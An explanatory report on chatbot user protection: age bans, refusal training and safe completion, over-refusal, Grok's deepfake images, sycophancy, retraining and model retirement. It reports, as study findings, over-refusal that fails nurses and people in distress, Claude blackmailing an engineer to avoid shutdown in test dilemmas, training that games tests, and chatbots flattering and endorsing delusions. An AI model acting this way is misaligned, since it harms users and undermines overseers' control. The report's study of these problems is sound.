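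The platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. In December 2026, Meta said it had removed more than 1.5 million Facebook and Instagram accounts over the ban's first year, according to Smalley (2026) in *Under pressure from Australia*. These numbers are a poor measure of success, because one child may have several accounts and can open another after losing one.

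eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15, and their parents, shortly before or around the start of the rule and again about three months later. The share of children with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used such a platform in the previous four weeks fell much less, from 85.9% to 81.5%.

The difference arises because people can watch videos or read posts without an account. About 13% of the children had an account before the rule but not after it, and most of them kept using the platforms. A chatbot that people can use without logging in would leave the same gap.

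Half of the children who still had accounts said a platform had never asked them to confirm their age. Another 18.2% said a check had got their age wrong, and 10.9% said a parent had helped them get around it. Only 7.4% mentioned a VPN, a tool that can make a user appear to be in another country. Most children didn't need a workaround, so stricter enforcement could still make a large difference. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) describes a commercial survey that found a similar problem. Only 31% of the children had ever had a face scan, and close to half of those said they had passed as over 16.

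The survey also looked for side effects. The share of children using messaging apps every day rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and daily online gaming rose slightly. How often children used AI chatbots did not change significantly, which is some evidence against the fear that children shut out of social media will turn to chatbots instead. But so few had stopped using social media that most had no need for a substitute.

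Among children who had used social media in the previous four weeks, the share whose parents didn't know about it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. Some children may have started to hide their use, and some parents may have assumed that the ban was working. eSafety also suggests that publicity before the rule may have made parents unusually attentive at the time of the first survey.

All these changes were measured over time, without a comparison group of similar children who weren't under the rule, so the school year and ordinary shifts in fashion could explain some of them. eNCA's *Australia teen social media ban has little impact* (2026) reports that separate researchers also found little effect on teenagers' scrolling habits. In response, the government plans to double the maximum penalties and let eSafety compel companies to show what they have done to keep under-16s out, according to Deccan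 Chronicle's *Australia Toughens Kids' Social Media Ban, Doubles Potential Penalties for Tech Firms* (2026).

Age checks might work better or worse on chatbots than on social networks. Teenagers want to be on the same social network as their friends, but this matters less with a private chatbot, so they may try less hard to get around the check. However, a teenager shut out of one chatbot can switch to another as easily as a suspended user can.

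### Protecting minors without checking everyone

There are good reasons to protect minors more than adults. Teenagers differ from adults, on average, in impulse control, emotional regulation and how they perceive risk, and OpenAI cites these differences to explain its restrictions. Minors also can't consent to a risk in the way a 40-year-old can when deciding to use a companion app they know may be bad for them. The argument about consent is stronger for a 13-year-old than for someone a month short of 18, and it doesn't necessarily require a ban, since a parent could give permission instead.

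Age is a crude measure of vulnerability. Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres were adults when conversations with ChatGPT led them into delusions, so an age check would not have protected them. If the problem is the chatbot's flattery, reducing it protects vulnerable adults as well as teenagers, including teenagers who have lied about their age.

Everyone also has to give up some privacy, because a company can't identify minors without assessing adults too. This matters more for a chatbot than for a shop selling alcohol, since people tell chatbots things they may not have told anyone else and may not want linked to their legal name. Having a separate company check ages, as OpenAI does, reduces the risk, but users then have to trust that company to delete their documents.

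Excluding minors may also cut off useful conversations. A teenager may ask a chatbot about bullying or sexuality because they are afraid to ask a parent. No one has shown how often such conversations help, or how many of these teenagers would talk to a person if they couldn't use the chatbot. Those who keep using it under a false age get the adult version and have a new reason not to tell their parents when something goes wrong.

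For a general assistant, a teen version therefore seems better than excluding minors, provided that it behaves more safely. Excluding them is easier to defend for an app built around sexual or romantic relationships, because making it suitable for a 13-year-old would mean removing most of it. In either case, companies should expect some teenagers to reach the adult chatbot and design it with them in mind.

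## Refusing, redirecting and ending the conversation

Once a teenager gets past an age check, only the chatbot's replies protect them, as is the case for adults. The most familiar safeguard in those replies is refusal, which leaves the account open. Refusal works best when a single message asks for something plainly dangerous, but many harmful conversations never contain such a message.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

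A refusal can come from the model itself or from a classifier that checks the conversation. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its o1 and o3 models to refuse. Developers attach the company's written policy to a risky prompt and tell a model to consult it before answering. A second model discards unsafe answers. They then train the new model on the remaining answers and the reasoning behind them, but leave the policy out of the prompt, so the model has to learn to apply the policy without seeing it. Further training rewards the model for refusing when it should.

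A classifier works even if this training fails. It can block the user's request or withhold the model's reply. Checking the reply helps when a user has disguised the request, because the dangerous details usually still have to appear in the answer. OpenAI uses classifiers to block ChatGPT replies that go against the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and people who haven't logged in. In August 2025 it acknowledged that some replies had slipped through, usually because the classifier had rated them as less serious than they were. A lower threshold for blocking would catch more of these replies but also block more harmless ones.

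### Partial answers instead of flat refusals

A model that has learned when to refuse can be very sensitive to wording. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 twice for the same information, the electrical details needed to ignite a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused outright when it began "Tell me how to light" the compound. The refusal depended on the user's apparent intent, which is easy to disguise.

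OpenAI's alternative, *safe completion*, judges the reply instead. The model first learns three kinds of reply: a full answer to a harmless request, general guidance without operational details when a topic is restricted, and a refusal with a reason and safer alternatives when even a partial answer would be dangerous. The next stage of training scores each reply:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score, each from 0 to 1, so a completely unsafe reply earns nothing however helpful it is. For example, dangerous instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal 0.1 and 1, and a refusal with useful alternatives 0.6 and 1. The rewards are then 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the refusal with alternatives. If the scores were added instead, the dangerous instructions would earn 1, almost as much as the bare refusal's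 1.1.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with an AI model grading the replies. They compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise, though it did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with illegal acts. On malicious prompts in general, its safe replies scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which by definition gives a flat refusal the lowest mark.

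The researchers also had people compare replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, without showing them OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison | Measure | Refusal training | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | Replies judged safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair | Judged more helpful than the other | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Replies judged safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Judged more helpful than the other | 32% | 56% |

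The controlled pair gives better evidence than the comparison between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in much more than their safety training. The safety gain in the controlled pair is small, and Yuan and colleagues treat it as a tie. But the share of replies that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third, which suggests that safe completion makes the remaining failures less severe.

Some innocent users get less help as a result. When GPT-5 received the engineering version of the pyrotechnics question, it gave no figures and referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data. A licensed fireworks technician would have got more help from o3. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more conservative design, in which the model refuses the same requests as before but explains its refusals and offers constructive alternatives.

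Seven people at OpenAI wrote the safe-completion paper. Its results by category cover illegal acts, sexual content, hate and private information, so they don't show whether the method helps with delusions or emotional reliance.

### When there is nothing to refuse

OpenAI gives the example of a user who enthusiastically says they can drive around the clock because they have gone two nights without sleep and realised they are invincible. The user hasn't asked for anything, so there is nothing to refuse. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT might miss the danger or take the remark as play, and then reinforce the belief by exploring it curiously. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest.

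Delusional spirals pose the same problem over a longer period. Allan Brooks started with a question about pi, which a chatbot would have no good reason to refuse. Suppose a filter rates the risk of each message from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.8. A thousand messages rated 0.3 would all pass, even if the conversation convinced someone that they had overturned mathematics. Adding up the ratings would stop the spiral, but it would also stop a historian who spent a month discussing a war. To tell these conversations apart, the system has to assess what the user has come to believe and whether the chatbot has encouraged it.

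Planning violence falls somewhere in between. A request for help with a weapon can justify a refusal by itself, but a question about when a building closes is alarming only if the user has already talked about attacking the people inside. OpenAI's policy on illegal acts takes stated intent into account. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information it would give to others.

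When a user expresses a delusion, it is usually better for the chatbot to disagree and keep talking. OpenAI published an example in which a user says that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT takes the fear seriously but says plainly that no aircraft can do this. It then offers a calming exercise and suggests talking to a friend, a doctor or a crisis line. OpenAI chose the example, which ends before the user replies, so it shows how the company wants ChatGPT to respond but not how a frightened person would react.

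A referral to a helpline is useful when the person knows they are in trouble. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to the 988 crisis line in the United States, Samaritans in the UK and an online directory elsewhere. Unlike a flat refusal, this offers them a human to talk to. But the driver who feels invincible also feels wonderful, and sees no reason to call. Even people who feel desperate may ignore a referral, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT repeatedly directed Adam Raine to help before his death. The number of referrals doesn't measure how many people got help.

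### Why safeguards are weaker in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in an August 2025 post that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of its safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. Refusals are therefore least dependable in the conversations where harm has had the most time to build up. The post did not explain why this happens, but one possibility is that a long history contains many examples of the chatbot going along with the user, and the model continues the pattern. This would fit Mehta and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's earlier messages had the largest accumulated influence on its later ones.

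In October 2025, after an update to GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in longer conversations. It tested them on a new set of conversations based on real-world scenarios and chosen because models were likely to fail on them. A high score on such difficult cases is encouraging, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't make clear whether the figure covers replies or whole conversations. If it covers whole conversations, fewer than one in 20 went wrong. But if it covers replies, a conversation with 20 risky moments would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one bad reply, assuming a 5% failure rate and independent failures.

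The same update scored lower on another test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable replies to a difficult set of requests for self-harm instructions rose from 80.5% to 89.0%. OpenAI had picked cases its models handled badly, so ordinary users would see a much lower rate of unacceptable replies.

In May 2026, OpenAI reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others, but it did not give the starting scores. If the share of safe replies to suicidal users rose by half, it can't have started above 67%, because the final score can't exceed 100%. Either the new test was harder than the one in October, or the safeguards had become less reliable since then. Outsiders can't tell which without the scores and the test conversations.

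In the same announcement, OpenAI introduced the safety summaries, which carry warning signs from one chat to another. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could lead ChatGPT to treat an innocent question as suspicious. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries in ordinary chats. The summaries therefore seem to do little harm on average, but a few people with seriously wrong summaries would barely change that average.

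### Who bears the cost of over-refusal

To measure over-refusal, researchers give a model harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones and count how many it refuses. They also have to include dangerous requests, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. Yuan and colleagues used both kinds of request in a set of 620 biology prompts. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model was as safe as the refusal-trained one and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. The helpfulness score covers both harmless and risky prompts, so it doesn't show how many harmless questions either model refused.

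An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users get refused. Suppose a model refuses 10% of harmless requests that look dangerous, and only 1% of all harmless requests look dangerous. It then wrongly refuses about one harmless request in 1,000 for that reason, which most people would never notice. But if nearly all of a toxicologist's questions look dangerous, the chance of at least one refusal in 20 questions is about 88%.

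Nurses who ask about overdoses face the same problem, as do virologists and crime writers. Safe completion helps some of them more than others. Under OpenAI's revised policy, ChatGPT can describe common methods of car theft in broad terms, which is probably enough for a novel. A virologist may need the details that the policy withholds. Professionals can at least turn to a reference book or a colleague, though this takes time.

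A person in distress may have nowhere else to go for help. If someone mentions suicidal thoughts for the first time and the chatbot replies only that it can't help with that, they may not bring it up again. A filter that reacts to explicit words could also block a survivor of sexual abuse who is trying to describe what happened. Over-refusal may do the most harm to the people the safeguards are supposed to protect. The tests by Yuan and colleagues can't show how often this happens, because they grade replies and don't track what happens to users.

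### Letting Claude end a conversation

Since August 2025, Claude has been able to close a chat as well as refuse a request. Anthropic directs Claude to do this only as a last resort, after it has tried several times to redirect the user and failed and there is no hope of a productive conversation, or when the user explicitly asks it to. The user's other chats stay open. Users can still edit earlier messages in the closed chat, so that they don't lose long conversations that matter to them.

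Anthropic's concern for the model's welfare draws on tests it ran before releasing Claude Opus 4. The tests examined how the model responded to harmful requests, such as those for sexual content involving minors or for help with large-scale violence. In simulations, Claude tended to end such conversations when it could, and Anthropic reported "a pattern of apparent distress" when real users sought harmful content. This is weak evidence that a model can suffer, because a model trained on human writing can produce signs of distress whether or not it feels anything. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status and describes the feature as a precaution with little downside.

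Ending a chat works as a user-side measure, even though the model triggers it, because it stops the person from sending more messages in that chat. It looks a little like a punishment, since it usually follows persistent abuse, but its stated purpose is to protect the model, and the user keeps the account. A suspension is far harsher, and even a session cap can be more disruptive, because it also interrupts people who have done nothing wrong.

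Claude's ability to end a chat adds little protection against harm to people, because Claude should already have refused several times before using it. Ending the chat could still help if more pressure would eventually have worn down the safeguards, but a user can edit an earlier message and try again without the refusals that followed it.

The exception for users who may be about to harm themselves or others is sensible but hard to apply. Someone in a crisis may insult the chatbot, and someone who keeps asking for help with an attack may be about to carry one out. In both cases, the behaviour that would justify ending the chat may also be a reason to keep it open. Anthropic expects that the vast majority of users will never encounter the feature. When a journalist tried to trigger it for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, Claude kept chatting.

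### Grok's image tool

In May 2025, the first cases surfaced of people on the social network X asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. By late December this had become a trend. Grok posted the results publicly, and Bryant reports in *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* that at one point users could create and share more than 6,000 sexualised deepfakes an hour. Unlike in a delusional spiral, the victims were usually not the users, and a single request was enough to do the harm. Blocking the output therefore suits this problem well, but X tried other measures first.

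X began by warning users. On January 3, 2026, its safety team said that it removes illegal content and permanently suspends accounts, and that people who prompted Grok to make such content could face legal consequences. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) noted that the statement offered no apology for how Grok worked. The people who made the requests deserved blame, but the threat left the tool available to anyone willing to take the risk.

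On January 9, X stopped Grok's account from producing images for people who didn't pay for a subscription. Fewer people could then use the account to make images, and payment records may have made the remaining users easier to identify. But the change didn't protect women from subscribers who altered their pictures, and people could still use X's image-editing feature or Grok's separate app.

The third measure changed what the system would produce. On January 14, X announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing images of real people to show them "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that this applied to everyone on X, including premium subscribers. DW quotes the company as saying it had also begun to block some image generation by location. But TechSpot notes reports that people could easily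 get around the new restriction.

Regulators treated the episode as a failure by the company as well as by its users. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation on January 12. Three days later it welcomed the new measures but kept investigating what had gone wrong. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) announced in June that X and xAI had broken privacy law and had launched the tool without proper safeguards. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that xAI accepted some of the commissioner's recommendations, but that the commissioner found the violation was continuing.

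### The European ban on nudification

The Grok images caused an international outcry, and the European Union later banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

The law sets different tests for providers, which offer an AI system, and deployers, which use one. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider may not offer a system designed to make such images. It also may not offer a general image tool that lacks reasonable safeguards to reliably prevent them if people could foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without significant technical changes. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system to deliberately make such material, so an accidental image doesn't count.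 The wider AI Act doesn't treat people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, so most private users are covered by other laws instead, including national criminal law.

The regulation's examples of safeguards include refusal training and content filters, which change what the system produces, and usage restrictions and abuse detection, which can limit what users do. Providers don't have to use all of them, but the safeguards they use must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The safeguards must also allow for foreseeable attempts to get around them. X's warning in early January would almost certainly have failed this test. The subscriber limit would probably have failed too, because paying users could still make the images. Whether the later block would have passed depends on how easily people could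 get around it.

Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudification tools has started unevenly. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament were concerned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it. The day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Sites built to make fake nude images have little reason to start refusing requests for them, so regulators may have to go through the companies that help users find these sites. Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026) reports that the Commission is asking Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms.

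## Retraining, rerouting and retiring models

A filter can block a bad reply, but the model that wrote it may write a similar one in the next conversation. A company can change what the chatbot tends to say by retraining the model, sending sensitive messages to a different one, or withdrawing the original. These measures can help with delusional spirals and emotional reliance, where there may be no single message to refuse. They also change the chatbot for people whose conversations were going well.

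### The flattering update of April 2025

Retraining can make a model worse. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example, the main signal gives an honest reply 1 point and a flattering one 0.6, while thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users give them 0.5 and 1. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest reply wins by 0.90 to 0.68. If it counts for only half, the flattering reply wins by 0.80 to 0.75 with the same scores from each signal.

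*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up usually comes soon after a reply, so it can't reflect how the reply affects the user's beliefs over the following month.

None of the tests that could have stopped the release measured sycophancy. The safety tests focused on malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. OpenAI researchers were already studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Some experts who tried the model by hand reported that it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in a small trial liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

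The release was complete on a Friday. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the software adds to every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. A company that keeps its old models can therefore undo a bad update quickly, but it also brings back the old model's faults. Allan Brooks began his conversation about pi in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update.

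OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to hold back a model because of its behaviour even if users in trials like the model. The second promise will be harder to keep, because it means trusting a few testers' unease even when the numbers are favourable.

### How OpenAI retrained ChatGPT for users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI announced a more deliberate attempt. It had retrained GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. The procedure had five steps:

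1. Define the problem. Detailed guides set out what, say, emotional reliance looks like and which replies are good or bad.
2. Measure how often it occurs, using tests, real conversations and research on users.
3. Ask outside mental health experts to check the definitions and policies.
4. Retrain the model and change the product around it.
5. Measure again and repeat where necessary.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed, some by writing ideal replies and some by rating the model's. For the user who says they prefer talking to AIs over real people, the model reply thanks them but says it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it. It then asks what makes talking to a chatbot feel easier. Unlike a refusal, this keeps the conversation going while pointing the user back to other people.

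OpenAI measured the results in three ways.

| Problem | Undesired replies in live use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Undesired replies according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Score on automated tests, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% fewer | 39% fewer | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 52% fewer | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer | 50% to 97% |

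The automated scores are percentages of good replies, so they need converting to reductions in the failure rate for comparison with the other columns. For emotional reliance, the failure rate fell from 50% to 3%, a reduction of 94%. The reductions were 89% for psychosis and mania and 61% for self-harm. The estimated improvement on emotional reliance is 94%, 80% or 42%, depending on the measure.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of older model. The clinicians compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o, and if GPT-4o had handled these conversations better than August's GPT-5 did, there was less room for improvement. The conversations also differ, because OpenAI built the automated tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. This lowers the August scores and makes the gain look larger than the one ordinary users would notice.

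The automated grader and the clinicians also judged replies by different standards. The grader checks replies against OpenAI's guides, which helped to train the model, so a model can learn to satisfy the guides without satisfying a psychiatrist. The clinicians' ratings are a better check, although they came from the same network of experts that helped write ideal replies. OpenAI doesn't say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each reply.

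The clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time, which limits what any of these scores can mean. Two people who each approved half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians were roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A model that scores 97% follows one written standard closely, but a good clinician might still object to many of its replies.

The figures for live use cover real conversations, but OpenAI published only the relative change. It estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 100,000 in every billion. If 10% of these used to receive a bad reply, a 65% fall would cut the number from 10,000 to 3,500. If half did, it would fall from 50,000 to 17,500. The self-harm figure also reflects other safeguards that OpenAI introduced alongside the new model. The figures leave out conversations that the detection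 system misses, and the chatbot may be more likely to mishandle the ones that are hard to recognise.

All three measures are counts of replies, so they don't show what happened to the people who received them. Someone may read an excellent reply, dismiss it and open another chatbot. A fall in bad replies makes harm less likely, but it doesn't follow that 65% fewer people came to harm.

The improvement may have left other users slightly worse off. OpenAI reported that on about 4,000 short factual questions, the share the model answered correctly fell from 46% to 44%, and the share it answered with false information rose from 49% to 52%. The safety training may not have caused this, but someone who only wanted to look up a date gained nothing from the update and became slightly more likely to get a wrong answer.

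Outside testers confirmed part of the improvement. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on its earlier study found the new model significantly better in simulated mental health crises, but it still responded poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. OpenAI's automated score was highest on a similar problem, emotional reliance.

### How later models did on DelusionEval

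The most detailed independent test is DelusionEval, the replay of real conversations by Moore and colleagues. They cut the transcripts into passages of up to 20 messages and looked for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient or discouraging violence. For each behaviour, they kept up to 50 passages in which the original chatbot clearly showed it. They then tested 16 models from five companies, with GPT-5.1 judging the replies. The table gives the share of replies that showed each of four behaviours.

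| Model | Endorses a delusion | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm | Discourages violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4% | 90.8% | 28.0% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 21.1% | 70.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 59.2% | 37.4% | 14.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 71.9% | 37.4% | 20.6% |
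| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 5.7% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, almost never endorsed a delusion, while GPT-4o did so in more than a third of its replies. This is good evidence that OpenAI's models had improved, though the two models differ in far more than their training on distress. GPT-5.4 still expressed romantic interest in a fifth of replies to people who had courted a chatbot.

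Progress has not been steady. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, endorsed delusions in only 18.5% of replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than a smaller model from the same family. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason made no statistically clear difference. Moore and colleagues found that a large Qwen model's reasoning often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as fiction or roleplay.

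The small Qwen model shows why counting bad behaviour isn't enough. It rarely endorsed a delusion or declared its love, but it also discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of replies. If a company trained a model only to avoid harmful replies, the model could end up giving a suicidal person no useful ones. Some messages in these passages may not have called for an intervention, so the differences between models are more informative than how far each falls short of 100%.

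GPT-5.4 behaved worse when given longer conversation histories. For every 100 earlier messages the researchers added, the share of delusional replies rose by about 4 percentage points, the share claiming a close relationship rose by about 6, and discouragement of harm fell by about 4. These estimates control for how often the chatbot had shown the same behaviour earlier in the conversation, so imitating its earlier replies can't be the whole explanation.

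The results on violence and self-harm are the least certain, because the passages used to test whether models discourage them came from only four people for violence and six for self-harm. The test also left out the memory features that carry information between chats. OpenAI and Google helped fund the work, and both have models that did poorly in it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released new models, which may do better or worse.

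### Whether good behaviour carries over to new situations

Developers can train a model only on situations they have thought of or already seen. They hope the training will *generalise*, meaning that the model will also behave well in situations the training did not include. Generalisation matters a great deal for delusional spirals, because each user brings a different theory and the conversation may run for weeks.

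In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied the question with a different kind of misbehaviour. They tested Claude in fictional dilemmas, including one where the model is about to be shut down and can blackmail the engineer responsible over an affair. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of such cases. The Anthropic researchers then trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI making the right choice in very similar dilemmas, which reduced the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text.

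A set of examples with about one twenty-eighth as much text worked equally well. In these examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice, a situation quite unlike the test. The resulting model also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. By contrast, training the model on dilemmas like those in the test improved its test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it.

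The same could happen with distressed users. If a company trains a chatbot on a few hundred typical crisis conversations and then tests it on similar ones, a high score may be weak evidence of how it will respond to the next user like Allan Brooks. A better test would use kinds of conversation that the developers deliberately kept out of training.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that, in one test, Claude misbehaved significantly more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. They suspect that safety training applies partly to the character of Claude, and that when the model plays another character, it falls back on what it learned about AIs from stories and other text. If so, companion app users who give a chatbot a new name and personality may unintentionally weaken the effect of its safety training. The researchers did not test this with real users, and their experiments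 used older models.

OpenAI had less success with a related method. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, its researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well, another on the same number about AIs behaving badly, and a third on neither. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training. The documents made a difference on multiple-choice questions that resembled them. But on most of the more realistic chat tests, the copy trained on documents about good AIs did no better than the one trained on documents about bad ones. On tasks where the model acts by itself, all three had about the same average scores.

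These results don't flatly contradict Anthropic's. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on positive stories and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. But they used different documents and followed them with only a little general chat training, whereas OpenAI put its copies through longer training in reasoning. OpenAI's experiment does show that training on documents about good behaviour isn't always enough by itself.

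Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic, saying that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The success of one method in May is compatible with this, since some training does carry over, but developers can't safely assume that theirs will.

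Known faults are becoming easier to fix. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design retraining methods for ten known problems, including sycophancy. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained for, in multi-turn audits and on larger models, and they outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. Anthropic cautions that nobody tested whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. The agents also had ready-made tests, whereas OpenAI's release process had no such test for sycophancy in April 2025.

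### Sending sensitive messages to another model

Routing can protect users of an older model before the company retrains or withdraws it. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

The safer model has to continue from everything the previous one said. DelusionEval comes close to testing this, because it puts each model into a conversation that another chatbot, most often GPT-4o, helped to write. Its results suggest that routing from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 would prevent most replies that endorse a delusion, even in the middle of a delusional spiral. But ChatGPT switches models message by message, and many messages in a spiral look ordinary, so the user's next message may go back to the original model. OpenAI's October announcement gives no separate results for routing, so it is unclear how often the system reroutes the conversations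 that need it.

Many users object to being switched to another model without being asked. The dispute began when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and complaints filled ChatGPT's forum on Reddit, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. OpenAI had removed the choice of older models, and a system users couldn't see now decided which model would answer. Safety routing raises the same complaint in more personal conversations. Someone who has paid for a particular model confides in it and gets a reply in a different voice, and ChatGPT identifies the new model only if they ask.

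There is a reasonable case for switching models without asking the user. Companies don't ask permission before blocking a dangerous reply, and a person in crisis may be unable to compare two models. A wrongly rerouted user also loses much less than a wrongly suspended one. These reasons justify the switch better than they justify not telling the user about it. OpenAI could explain routing when people choose a model and label the affected replies, although a label might frighten someone who already thinks they are being watched.

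### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users had wanted more time to move their work, such as creative brainstorming, to another model. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13.

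OpenAI's official reason for retiring GPT-4o was low demand. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure understates the model's popularity among those who could use it, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers. OpenAI was also facing several wrongful death lawsuits that mentioned GPT-4o (Small, 2026).

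The loss was severe for some of the remaining users. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o, and one woman told the BBC that the "death" of her AI husband, Barry, had left her in tears. After the first removal, the researcher Huiqian Lai analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X. The Free Press Journal reports that more than 33% described the chatbot as more than a tool and 22% as a companion. People who post about a loss are probably more upset than those who don't, so these figures can't show how common grief was among all users.

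The #keep4o movement also objected to how OpenAI had handled the retirement. Its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused the company of breaking public promises about how long GPT-4o would last and of failing to give "plenty of notice". OpenAI gave fifteen days, which is short notice for someone who has talked to the same model every day for a year. Moving to a newer model didn't guarantee stability either. OpenAI had cited improvements in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as a reason users could now switch, but it withdrew GPT-5.1 on March 11, only 26 days after GPT-4o, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

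GPT-4o's behavior in DelusionEval made a good safety case for retiring it. But some of its users had written novels or planned lessons with it and had never been in danger. Others may have been both attached to the model and at risk from it, and for them the retirement removed a source of comfort as well as harm.

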